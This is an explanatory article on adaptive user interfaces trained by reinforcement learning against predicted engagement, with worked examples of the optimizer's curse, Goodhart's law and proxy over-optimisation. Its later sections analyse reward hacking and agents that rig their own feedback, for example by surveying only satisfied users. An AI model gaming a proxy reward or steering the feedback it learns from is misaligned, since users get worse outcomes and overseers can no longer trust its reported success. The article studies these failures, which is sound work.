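# Predicted user experience as a reward for adaptive interfaces, and what happens when the prediction is optimised

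## How an adaptive interface is rewarded for a predicted experience

An adaptive user interface changes its layout, content or behaviour in response to the person using it. Researchers have studied such interfaces since at least the 1980s. Many still follow hand-written rules, such as moving the most-clicked menu item to the top, but some recent designs learn from data which changes to make. The software can log clicks and time, but it cannot observe the person's experience. Some designs therefore use a prediction. One model estimates how engaged or how fast the user will be, and a second program adapts the interface to maximise that estimate.

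*Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where students look for online courses. The site can arrange the courses as a list or as a grid of two to five columns, change the type size, switch the colour theme, and replace detailed descriptions with summaries. While a student uses the site, the software has to choose a change or leave the page alone.

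### State, action, reward and policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, takes actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour so that the numbers add up to more over time. Todi, Bailly and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, apply its standard vocabulary to interfaces:

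- The state is everything that bears on the next decision. It combines the current design with the condition of the user: what the student knows, wants and has got used to.
- An action is an adaptation, for instance switching the course list to three columns. Doing nothing also counts as an action, and often it is the right one, because any change can surprise people or force them to relearn where things are.
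- The reward is a number that stands for how much the adaptation benefits the user.
- The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

The best policy, π*, is the one with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \pi\,\right]$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the first adaptation, r₁ is the reward for the second, and so on. E is the average over what may happen when the agent follows policy π. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

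*Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for the Intelligent Adaptation of User Interfaces* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype with five layouts, two themes, three font sizes and three settings for how much information to display, which makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 90 designs. The user is described by a preferred value for each of the same four features, so there are also 90 possible users, and 90 × 90 = 8,100 states. Thirteen actions each set one feature to one value, and a fourteenth, "no operate", leaves the page as it is. The problem is small enough to fit in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, 113,400 in all. Each entry estimates the total reward to come. After every step, the agent replaces the relevant entry with a tenth of its old value plus nine tenths of the sum of the reward just received and the discounted best entry for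 the new state.

### Why the reward has to be estimated

Rules can determine who won a chess game, but not whether a dark theme helped a student. Todi and colleagues call the usefulness of an adaptation latent, meaning that the software can't observe it directly and must infer it from clicks or viewing times, which are poor evidence. Usefulness also changes as people learn. Moving the enrolment button to the top of the page may help a newcomer who reads from top to bottom, but may hinder a regular visitor who already reaches for the old spot without looking.

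Asking students about their experience would be too slow for training the interface. *Using Interaction Data to Predict Engagement with Interactive Media* (Carlton, Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes people's own reports as reliable, but slow and expensive to collect and impractical at scale. Reinforcement learning makes the problem much worse because agents learn by trial and error. The 2024 prototype trained for 60,000 practice runs, each with several changes. No student would answer a questionnaire that many times, so the agent practised on simulated users and a formula supplied the reward.

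### A chain of substitutes

That formula is several steps removed from the student's actual experience. A questionnaire turns the experience into a score, a model then predicts engagement or performance from logged behaviour or from the design itself, and the agent maximises the model's output. A proxy reward is any measurable score that an agent maximises in place of what its designers want. A reward model is a function, usually learned from data, that outputs the agent's reward. When the function comes from research on how people use computers, known as human-computer interaction (HCI), the field calls it a predictive HCI model. Some of these models are equations for how long a hand takes to reach a target, and others are statistical fits to logs.

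ISO 9241-210 (2010) defines user experience as "a person's perceptions and responses" arising from the use, or the anticipated use, of a product, system or service. That includes irritation, pleasure, boredom and even dread before logging in. In *A Comparative Study on Reward Models for UI Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues (2023) narrow user experience to two measurable parts, satisfaction and engagement. Satisfaction is the extent to which a system meets a person's expectations. Engagement, in the definition Carlton and colleagues adopt, is the depth of a person's investment when interacting with a digital system. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, a student who finds the right course in forty seconds and leaves may be entirely satisfied but hardly engaged.

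Each part has a standard questionnaire. In the Questionnaire for User Interaction Satisfaction (QUIS), people use ten-point scales to rate a system overall and then its screens, terminology, learnability and capabilities. In the User Engagement Scale (UES), they use five-point scales to rate how much the system held their attention, how usable and attractive it was, and whether it was worth their time. Versions of the UES include a 31-item form and a 12-item short form. Both questionnaires touch on ease of use, so their scores are not fully independent.

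A single score also hides differences between its components. Carlton and colleagues collected 500 UES responses from viewers of an interactive episode of *Click*, a BBC technology programme, in which the audience picks its own path through the story. The overall mean was 3.87 out of 5, but usability averaged 4.10 and attention only 3.46, a difference that matters a good deal to a programme maker. Timing and selection also make the scores less representative. The survey came after the closing credits, so it missed people who had given up earlier, and those who saw it chose whether to answer. Even among viewers who finished and responded, about 15% had scores below 3.

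More information is lost when a model replaces the questionnaire. Carlton and colleagues computed 57 measures from each viewer's log and looked for those associated with high UES scores. Session length had the strongest association, with a rank correlation of .32 (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). Their best predictor, tested on 100 viewers it had not been trained on, reached an AUC of .66. Given one viewer from the more engaged half and one from the less engaged half, it ranks the pair correctly about two times in three, which is better than chance (one in two) but still weak. The viewers were also watching a television programme, so the result may not carry over to a course website.

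That study checked its logs against people's answers, but others define engagement from logs alone. In *Modelling and predicting User Engagement in mobile applications*, Barbaro, Grua and colleagues (2020) counted users of a waste-recycling app as engaged if no more than nine days passed between their actions or, in another version, if they made at least five interactions in two weeks. They chose the thresholds partly from informal interviews with staff at the company behind the app, and they warn that other apps would need different ones. This is a sensible way to decide who should get a reminder, but it doesn't draw on users' accounts of what using the app was like, so "engagement" here means something quite different from what a UES score measures.

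The reward model for the course website belongs to this second family. For the 2024 prototype, Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues had 25 master's students shop in an online catalogue and recorded their clicks, scrolls and other events. They computed engagement levels from the event counts, using measures from earlier studies, and trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict the level from the page's design. The model therefore predicts a score computed from logs rather than a student's answers to a questionnaire.

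Several details weaken the link further. The recorded sessions varied only the layout (grid or list) and the theme (light or dark), so the logs can't be used to compare font sizes or amounts of text, although the agent can change both. The researchers enlarged the data to 310 samples with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones. This may help the model fit, but the data still come from the same people. The model's mean squared error was 0.055. If that figure is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the reward, a typical error is about 0.23. The 2025 system then applied a predictor trained on shopping sessions like these to the course website and to a trip planner. Scrolling through a catalogue of goods may well mean interest, but someone planning a trip on a tight budget may keep scrolling because they haven't found anything affordable.

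What remains is the step from the model to the agent. The 2024 reward is a weighted average:

$$R = (1 - \sigma)\cdot G + \sigma \cdot I$$

G is the engagement that the model predicts for people in general, I is how closely the page matches this user's preferences, and σ sets the balance between them. All three range from 0 to 1. Suppose the model predicts an engagement of 0.6 for a page, and the page matches a student's preferences on three features out of four, so I = 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the reward is 0.675. This reward is the agent's only information about whether the student is better off. At σ = 0, the agent will switch everyone to the design with the highest predicted engagement, even students who strongly dislike it.

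The simulations support this. Across 1,000 test runs for each setting, agents trained with σ at 0 or 0.25 earned the highest scores and matched the simulated users' preferences least. Comparing the scores shows little, because each value of σ defines a different reward, but a real student would notice the mismatch. The value of I was exact in those runs only because the researchers had written the users' preferences themselves.

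An agent also demands more of a model than an analyst does, because it searches for the page that scores highest, whatever the reason, while an analyst applies the model to pages that people already use. Todi and colleagues plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which searches further by simulating many sequences of changes and concentrating on the promising ones.

### Long visits and many clicks

The same number in logged behaviour can be evidence for or against an interface, which is a worse problem than noise or missing information.

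The menu system of Todi and colleagues is rewarded for the predicted reduction in the seconds a user needs to select an item, with frequently used items counting for more. Rewarding speed is hard to dispute for a menu, because people use menus to get to something else. But in their 2023 study plan, Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues list task completion time and the total number of user actions among the measures from which they compute engagement, citing both the *Click* study and the recycling-app study as sources for such measures. Among *Click* viewers, longer times were associated with higher engagement. If the same relation were applied to a course website, a student who needed eight minutes to find the enrolment button would be rated more engaged than one who needed one minute.

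*Intelligent Front-End Personalization* (Rajhans, 2026) describes an agent that gains reward for clicks and dwell time (how long a user stays on some content) and loses reward when users skip things. The paper counts both longer sessions and faster task completion as successes: sessions grew from 3.2 to 4.1 minutes, and task completion time fell by about 22%. Both could be true if people finished their tasks sooner and then kept browsing. But the results rest partly on synthetic data, and a reward based on clicks and dwell time can't distinguish users who choose to stay from users who are lost.

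In *The Frustrometer* (2026), a study of data visualisation tasks, participants reported more frustration when they had spent a larger share of their time stuck. The median correlation was .32, which happens to equal the correlation between session length and engagement among *Click* viewers. The evidence is weak because the study had only twelve participants. It is also difficult to apply to ordinary logs, which record total time but not time spent stuck.

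Short dwell times are also hard to interpret. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020) recounts Seki and Yoshida's hypothesis that a brief stay on a news article need not mean dissatisfaction, because some articles are short. In the web search research that Carlton and colleagues review, one study found that a click followed by a long dwell time was associated with satisfaction, but another linked longer dwell times and more scrolling to users who left without finding what they wanted.

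Action counts have the same problem, as the *Click* data show within one programme. The less engaged half of viewers pressed the "next" button 2,388 times, compared with 1,464 for the more engaged half, apparently to skip ahead. But the more engaged half moved between story segments slightly more often overall and made more active choices about their path. So a total count of actions does not separate impatience from interest. Carlton and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether bored viewers skip or viewers who skip never get the chance to become interested.

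The proposed correction is to add a limited amount of human feedback, meaning ratings, comparisons or survey answers that designers use to train or correct a reward. In the 2025 version of the course website, which the Valencia group later tested with students, each student watches pairs of short video clips of an interface changing and picks the one they prefer. A small neural network learns to predict these choices, and its output adjusts the engagement model's score before the agent receives it. The student answers a limited number of questions in advance, and the network then predicts the student's preferences during the agent's million training steps. The agent still maximises a prediction, but the prediction now depends partly on that student's choices.

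## Theory: why the interface with the best predicted score disappoints

Suppose the engagement predictor for the course website had no systematic bias, so that its overestimates and underestimates averaged out to zero. An agent that always picked the page with the highest prediction would still get, on average, a worse page than predicted. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens whenever someone ranks options by uncertain estimates and takes the top one. The top page usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the predictor overrates it.

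In symbols:

$$U = V + X$$

V is the page's true value to the user, X is the predictor's error, and U is the proxy. Choosing the largest U favours large V but also large X.

In the simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the true values differ, but less quickly than the original paper claimed. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. When the true values are 1 apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54 (the original paper reported 0.22).

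### Searching 10 pages or 500

An adaptive interface gives an agent many more than three options. The 14 actions of the 2024 prototype already allow 14³ = 2,744 sequences of three changes. To illustrate the effect of a larger search, suppose the real value V and the error X are independent standard normal variables (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The proxy, V + X, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and on average half of any proxy score is real value.

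The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the best-scoring page of 10 has an expected proxy score of 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 and an expected true value of half that, 1.09. For the best of 500, the figures are 4.29 and 2.15. Searching 500 pages instead of 10 almost doubles both the amount by which the score overstates the true value and the benefit to the user. The optimizer's curse alone is therefore a reason to distrust the winning score, but not to search fewer pages.

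Now suppose 1% of the candidates are faulty, with a true value of −1 and a proxy of 8. Such a page might hide the enrolment button behind a banner, so that students click repeatedly and the predictor counts the clicks as engagement. An ordinary page has less than a one in a hundred million chance of scoring above 8, so the search picks a faulty page whenever the candidates include one. The chance that n candidates include none is 0.99ⁿ. For 50 candidates that is 0.605, and the expected true value of the chosen page is 0.605 × 1.59 − 0.395 × 1 = 0.57.

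| Pages searched | Proxy, no faulty pages | True value, no faulty pages | Proxy, 1% faulty | True value, 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.73 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 5.08 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 4.29 | 2.15 | 7.98 | −0.98 |

With faulty pages in the pool, the expected true value peaks at about 0.92 when the agent searches around 15 pages. By about 100 pages the gain is almost gone, and beyond that the user would do better with a page picked at random. The proxy keeps rising throughout. Raising the proxy after the true objective has started to fall is called over-optimisation.

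The usual check on a predictor, its correlation with the true value, would not reveal the problem. Across all pages, the faulty ones lower that correlation only from .71 to .56, which is still much higher than the .32 between session length and questionnaire scores among the *Click* viewers.

Designers also find more faulty pages by asking people about the top-ranked pages than about random ones. If they ask students about 20 random pages, the sample has only an 18% chance of including a faulty one. A search through 500 pages turns up five faulty ones on average, all at the top of the ranking, so asking about the top five or ten would find them at once. Designers would have to repeat the check after each correction, because a retrained predictor will overrate a new set of pages. Real faults will also be less obvious than a score of 8 among scores that rarely pass 4. But real candidates often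 resemble one another and share their errors, so 500 near-copies of a page carry less risk than 500 independent pages.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with less reliable estimates shrunk more. In the example without faulty pages, this means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when some predictions are less reliable than others. A page with a score of 2 and an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.0, while a page with a score of 3 and an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6 and falls behind. This would suit the course website, whose predictor had data on layouts and themes but none on font sizes. It does little about faulty pages, though. A designer who knows only the ordinary pages would halve the faulty page's score from 8 to 4, and that page would still rank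 first.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for almost any case in which a measure gets worse after it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that often occur together.

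Regressional Goodhart is the same effect as the optimizer's curse. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the top scores.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple or has too little data. Suppose shoppers in the logs engaged more with three columns than with two, and more with four than with three. A straight line through those points would predict even more engagement with twelve columns, where titles would be too narrow to read. Another cause is a change in the relationship itself. Users may welcome one adaptation per visit but no longer recognise the site after ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional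 and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change is abrupt. The faulty pages in the constructed example are extremal failures.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link that made the measure informative. Students who are interested in a course tend to scroll further down its description. If the agent spreads the same text over a longer page, everyone scrolls further without becoming more interested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel case from language models, where informative answers may be both longer and better, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better. Designers can't detect this failure by collecting more logs of the same sort. They would have to change the page length and then ask people what they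 thought.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals. If course providers learn that the site promotes whatever has high predicted engagement, they can rewrite their descriptions as cliffhangers. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the possibly apocryphal story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

### How extreme the errors can be

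The constructed example went wrong because a few errors were enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends in general on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how quickly large discrepancies become rare. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Harm is more likely when the tail is long.

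In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse an agent that accepts only options whose proxy exceeds a rising threshold t. They assume that true value V and error X are independent. If the error has a light tail, like that of a normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without limit as t rises. If the error's tail is heavy enough, and heavier than that of true value, expected true value falls back to that of an option picked at random.

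If the true value and the error are both standard normal, a page with a proxy score of 8 most likely has a true value of about 4 and an error of about 4, because two moderately rare events together are more likely than one extremely rare event. If the error is heavy-tailed, one huge error is the more likely explanation, and the score then carries almost no information about the page.

Independence between error and page quality also limits the damage, because a better page always has a better chance of passing the threshold. Further search can undo earlier gains, but it can't leave the user worse off than a random choice would. The constructed example did worse than a random choice because its large errors occurred on bad pages. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formalisation that doesn't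 assume it.

Keeping the agent close to its original behaviour does not always make optimisation safe. Developers of language models often try to do this by subtracting a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy has a heavy tail under the original policy, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no penalty.

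Suppose, as a constructed example, that the chance of a score above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. A policy that raises the chance of scores above 10 from one in a hundred to one in ten increases the average score by about 1.6, at a KL divergence of 0.14. Raising the chance of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand increases the average by about 2.0, at a divergence of only 0.006. The way to raise the average score with the least divergence is therefore to produce an extremely high score very occasionally, and nothing guarantees that this benefits the user.

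Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that score text for heavy tails and found distributions mostly consistent with light ones, though one test on random text was ambiguous. For interfaces, the tail depends on how the reward is defined. The course website's reward runs from 0 to 1, so it can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Raw dwell time might, because a student who leaves a tab open over lunch looks far more engaged than anyone who is reading. Capping dwell time would limit that error, but faulty pages could still reach the cap, and the faulty pages described above also had bounded scores.

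### What the reward leaves out

Optimising a proxy can disappoint even without random error, because the proxy can measure some things perfectly and omit others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and an agent whose reward depends on only some of them. The person always prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. The agent keeps increasing its proxy reward for as long as it can.

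Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content, and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. The designers reward only ad revenue and engagement quality, since well-being is extremely hard to measure.

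In a constructed example, the two rewarded attributes start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. As the agent shifts resources towards the rewarded attributes, all four reach 5 and utility rises to its maximum of 20. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the agent continues. It stops when the rewarded attributes are at 7.07 each and the others are at zero. The proxy and utility are then both 14.1, which leaves utility lower than at the start.

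Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's changes settle down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. They also give the condition under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. "Any given level" doesn't literally apply to a course website, because a student can limit the harm by closing the browser. The rise and fall in the recommender example doesn't require utility to fall without limit.

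The same model explains why updating the proxy helps. An attribute matters according to its sensitivity, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's term for how much utility it adds for the resources it uses. At the start of the example, the two rewarded attributes have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two only about 0.07, so the designers chose well. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, and beyond that point the omitted attributes matter more. Designers who checked then would stop the agent or change its reward.

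The formal guarantee has three conditions. People must know which attributes currently matter most, the agent must move slowly relative to how often they check it, and it must not destroy value unless doing so improves the proxy. Without the last condition, the safest plan in the worst case is to switch the agent off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's alternative is to forbid the agent to alter anything the reward doesn't include. For instance, a site could fix the position of every button that regular visitors already know. But it is difficult to list everything that has to stay fixed.

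A reward can also include too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that reward a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose the agent earns 20 points when a student enrols and 1 point for each week the student spends reading course descriptions, and a student who enrols doesn't return for 50 weeks. Enrolment then averages about 0.4 points a week, while a student who keeps browsing earns the agent 1 point a week, so the agent does best by keeping students undecided. In the paper's own example, even a small reward for the intermediate step produces this result.

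### When a proxy is safe to maximise

These failures raise the question of whether any imperfect proxy is safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true reward 1) above cleaning both other rooms (true reward 2).

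Most of the apparent room for simplified rewards disappears once the agent can act at random. For example, three page layouts might have true values of 3, 2 and 1 and proxy scores of 2, 1 and 1. The proxy doesn't distinguish the second layout from the third, but it never puts two layouts in the wrong order. If the agent shows the best layout a quarter of the time and the worst one otherwise, the average proxy score is 1.25 and the average true value is 1.5. Always showing the middle layout gives a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 2. The mixture therefore gets a higher proxy score even though it is worse for the user.

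Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general result. If the agent can adjust its probabilities freely, even within a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward is constant. The same holds when only policies that nearly maximise the proxy are considered. With a finite list of policies, such as the fixed rules "in this state, take this action", useful unhackable proxies always exist. The 2024 prototype's table leads to a rule of that kind, but the theorem doesn't imply that its engagement predictor is one of the unhackable proxies.

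Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, including a pair that no realistic search would ever reach, so a hackable proxy may do no harm in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser requirement, that the proxy correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as the site's current behaviour. It defines hacking as maximising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than under the base policy. The example with 1% faulty pages meets this definition. If the base policy picks pages at random, the correlation is .56 and the expected true value is −0.01, whereas the page with the highest predicted score out of 500 has an expected true value of −0.98. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions,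 that feedback can repair a proxy so that maximising it does at least as well as the reference policy. For an adaptive interface, that would mean doing no worse than the page without adaptation.

### When behaviour is a poor guide to preference

So far, we have treated the user's true value as one well-defined number. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider people who do things they would rather not do. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

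In the model, each person has an impulsive self and a considered self, and only the considered self's benefit counts as utility. After each item on a platform, such as a post or a video, the considered self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self takes another item automatically with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. An item that the considered self wants is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. As long as the person visits at all, the expected session length T and utility S are:

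$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the person wants. The second covers the part after that, when the considered self would stop but the impulsive self continues, so moreishness lengthens sessions and lowers utility.

Let W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. With no moreishness, the average session has 5 items and a utility of 5. At p = 0.5 the session grows to 6 items and utility falls to 4. At p = 0.8 the session has 9 items and utility is 1, and at p = 5/6 it has 10 items and utility is zero. If p goes any higher, the person stops visiting. A platform that maximises session length will therefore choose p = 5/6, where its users gain nothing. It could also have reached 10 items by raising q to 0.9 with no moreishness, which would have given a utility of 10,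 but session length alone can't distinguish the two cases.

If more tempting items are also better, say with v = 2 + p, making items more tempting raises utility at first. Utility peaks at about 6.5, when sessions average 6.2 items. Maximising session length raises that average to 14.5 items and brings utility back to zero.

The platform in this model has no profit motive and predicts without error. It could still harm its users, because it treats engagement (here, session length) as evidence of what they want. Predicting behaviour more accurately would therefore not prevent this harm. Kleinberg and colleagues also apply the model to design features such as autoplay and enforced breaks, whose effects depend on the content they accompany. The abrupt exit is probably the least realistic part, since it requires users to judge accurately what a visit is worth to them, and people with a habit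 may keep visiting even when visits leave them worse off.

### An agent that can steer the answers

Asking people what they want would address much of this, but it creates a new problem if the agent can affect the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies agents that learn their reward while maximising it. Its example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother. The child would ask her even if doing so reduced the reward by 1 under either goal, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

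Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can shift, on average, which reward it ends up with. They prove that relabelling the rewards of any riggable process can produce a case where the agent does something worse for every goal it might have. A stricter standard requires the process to be uninfluenceable, so that answers only reveal facts the agent can't change.

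A simulation of the example used a small grid where each step reduced the reward by 0.1, with the money just north of the start and the doctor's stethoscope just south. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knew this. Its reward was an average of the two goals as long as it asked neither parent, so it avoided the question and went for the money. It scored 4.9 under the averaged reward, but −0.1 under the goal both parents would have named. An agent that treated the mother's answer as settled, whether or not it asked, went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

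An adaptive interface could do something similar if it controlled its own surveys. It might ask for ratings just after a student has found a course and never after a failed search, or skip students who are likely to complain. Planning that includes the effect of the answers on later reward is enough to produce this behaviour, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. A website could approximate this by choosing in advance whom to ask and when, or by asking students who use a version without adaptation. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. This warning is in tension with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's case for regular updates, which assumes that the agent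 doesn't interfere with the people making them.

The 2025 course website avoids the problem because students choose between the clips before training starts, when the agent can't influence them. But nobody asks the students about the pages the agent finds later, and the faulty pages would be among those.

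## Planning with simulated users: adaptive menus

The menu system of Todi and colleagues also plans with a simulated user, a set of predictive HCI models that estimate how long a person would need to find each item in a changed menu. The agent looks for changes that save time.

The menus are vertical lists of up to 20 items, like the File menu of a word processor. Between sessions, the agent can move an item, swap two items, add or remove a separator line, move a group of items, swap two groups, or leave the menu unchanged. A menu with 15 items and up to eight separators allows more than 500 changes, or over 60 billion sequences of four. Planning several changes ahead matters because one change may improve the menu only after others have been made, as when related items have to move next to each other one at a time. The agent can also show the user only the final menu in a sequence.

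### Monte Carlo tree search in four steps

Monte Carlo tree search explores a small part of this space. It builds a tree with the current menu at the root. Each branch is a change, and each node is the menu that results from it. One iteration has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the branches with the highest scores until it reaches a menu with changes it hasn't tried yet.
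2. Expansion: it tries one of those changes and adds the new menu to the tree.
3. Simulation: it makes further changes at random, up to a fixed number of steps called the horizon, and the HCI models predict how much time each of them saves or costs.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the total to the record of every menu on the path back to the root.

The score in the first step is:

$$\text{UCT}_j = \frac{r_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_i}{n_j}}$$

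Here r_j is the total reward from all simulations that passed through menu j, n_j is the number of those simulations, and n_i is the same count for the menu one step above it. The first term is the average reward so far. The second term is larger for menus the program has rarely visited, and the constant C, which Todi and colleagues set to 1/√2, controls its weight.

Suppose the program has passed through the root 100 times. Change A has an average reward of 0.20 after 60 visits, so its score is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. Change B averages 0.10 after 5 visits, but its score is 0.10 + 0.68 = 0.78, so the program tries B next. If B still averages 0.10 after 40 visits, its score will be below A's. When the iterations run out, the program sets C to zero and makes the change with the highest average.

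Todi and colleagues allowed 400 iterations in their simulations, fewer than the number of possible first changes to the largest menus. If the program works as described, it tries each first change to these menus at most once and chooses the best of 400 estimates, each of which depends on one random continuation. Part of the chosen change's estimated advantage will be luck, which is the optimizer's curse again.

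### Three ways to find a menu item

The agent works with two facts about the user. One is interest, meaning each item's share of the clicks in the last session. The other is how well the user knows where an item is. A quantity called activation represents this, in a simplified form taken from ACT-R, a theory of human cognition:

$$B = \sum_j (T - T_j)^{-0.5}$$

T is the current time and T_j is the time of the user's jth selection of the item at that position, so recent and repeated selections raise B. A single selection four time units ago gives B = 0.5. Reading an item takes δ/(1 + B), where δ is the time a careful reader needs for an unfamiliar item, so at B = 0.5 reading takes two thirds of δ.

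Three models use these quantities to predict how long a selection takes:

- In serial search, the user reads from the top until the item appears. This favours menus with frequent items near the top.
- In foraging search, the user reads the first item of each group and skips the group if that item looks unrelated. This favours menus that group related items.
- In recall search, the user looks straight at the place where the item used to be, provided its activation there is at least 0.5. This favours leaving items where they are.

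All three models include a surprise penalty, T_c, a fixed time that the user loses when an item is not in the expected place. The search then continues more slowly. In the serial model, the user reads every further item at the cautious speed δ. In the foraging model, the user goes back to the top and reads everything. In the recall model, the user first checks nearby items and, if that fails, searches serially.

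The reward is the predicted saving per selection, weighted by each item's share of the clicks, and it can be negative.

### When the surprise penalty is too low

Suppose the course website has a menu with five items. "Search" is at the top and gets 20% of a student's selections, the next three items get 10% each, and "Enrol" is at the bottom with 50%. The student reads the items one at a time, taking 0.2 seconds for a familiar item and 0.3 seconds per item after a surprise. The example leaves out pointing time.

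Moving "Enrol" to the top saves four readings, or 0.8 seconds, on half of all selections, which is 0.40 seconds on average. But it pushes every other item down by one place, so the other half of the selections each cost the surprise penalty plus 0.3 seconds. Swapping "Enrol" with "Search" saves the same 0.40 seconds and surprises the student only when looking for "Search", which is now four places lower. The average savings per selection are therefore:

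$$\text{move: } 0.40 - 0.5\,(T_c + 0.3) \qquad\qquad \text{swap: } 0.40 - 0.2\,(T_c + 1.2)$$

| Surprise penalty | Move "Enrol" to the top | Swap "Enrol" and "Search" | No change | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.20 s | 0.14 s | 0 s | Move |
| 0.6 s | −0.05 s | 0.04 s | 0 s | Swap |
| 1.0 s | −0.25 s | −0.04 s | 0 s | No change |

If the designers set the penalty at 0.1 seconds, the agent moves "Enrol" to the top and predicts a saving of 0.20 seconds per selection. If the real penalty is 0.6 seconds, that move slows the student by 0.05 seconds per selection, and the agent should have made the swap instead. If the real penalty is 1.0 second, the agent should have left the menu unchanged.

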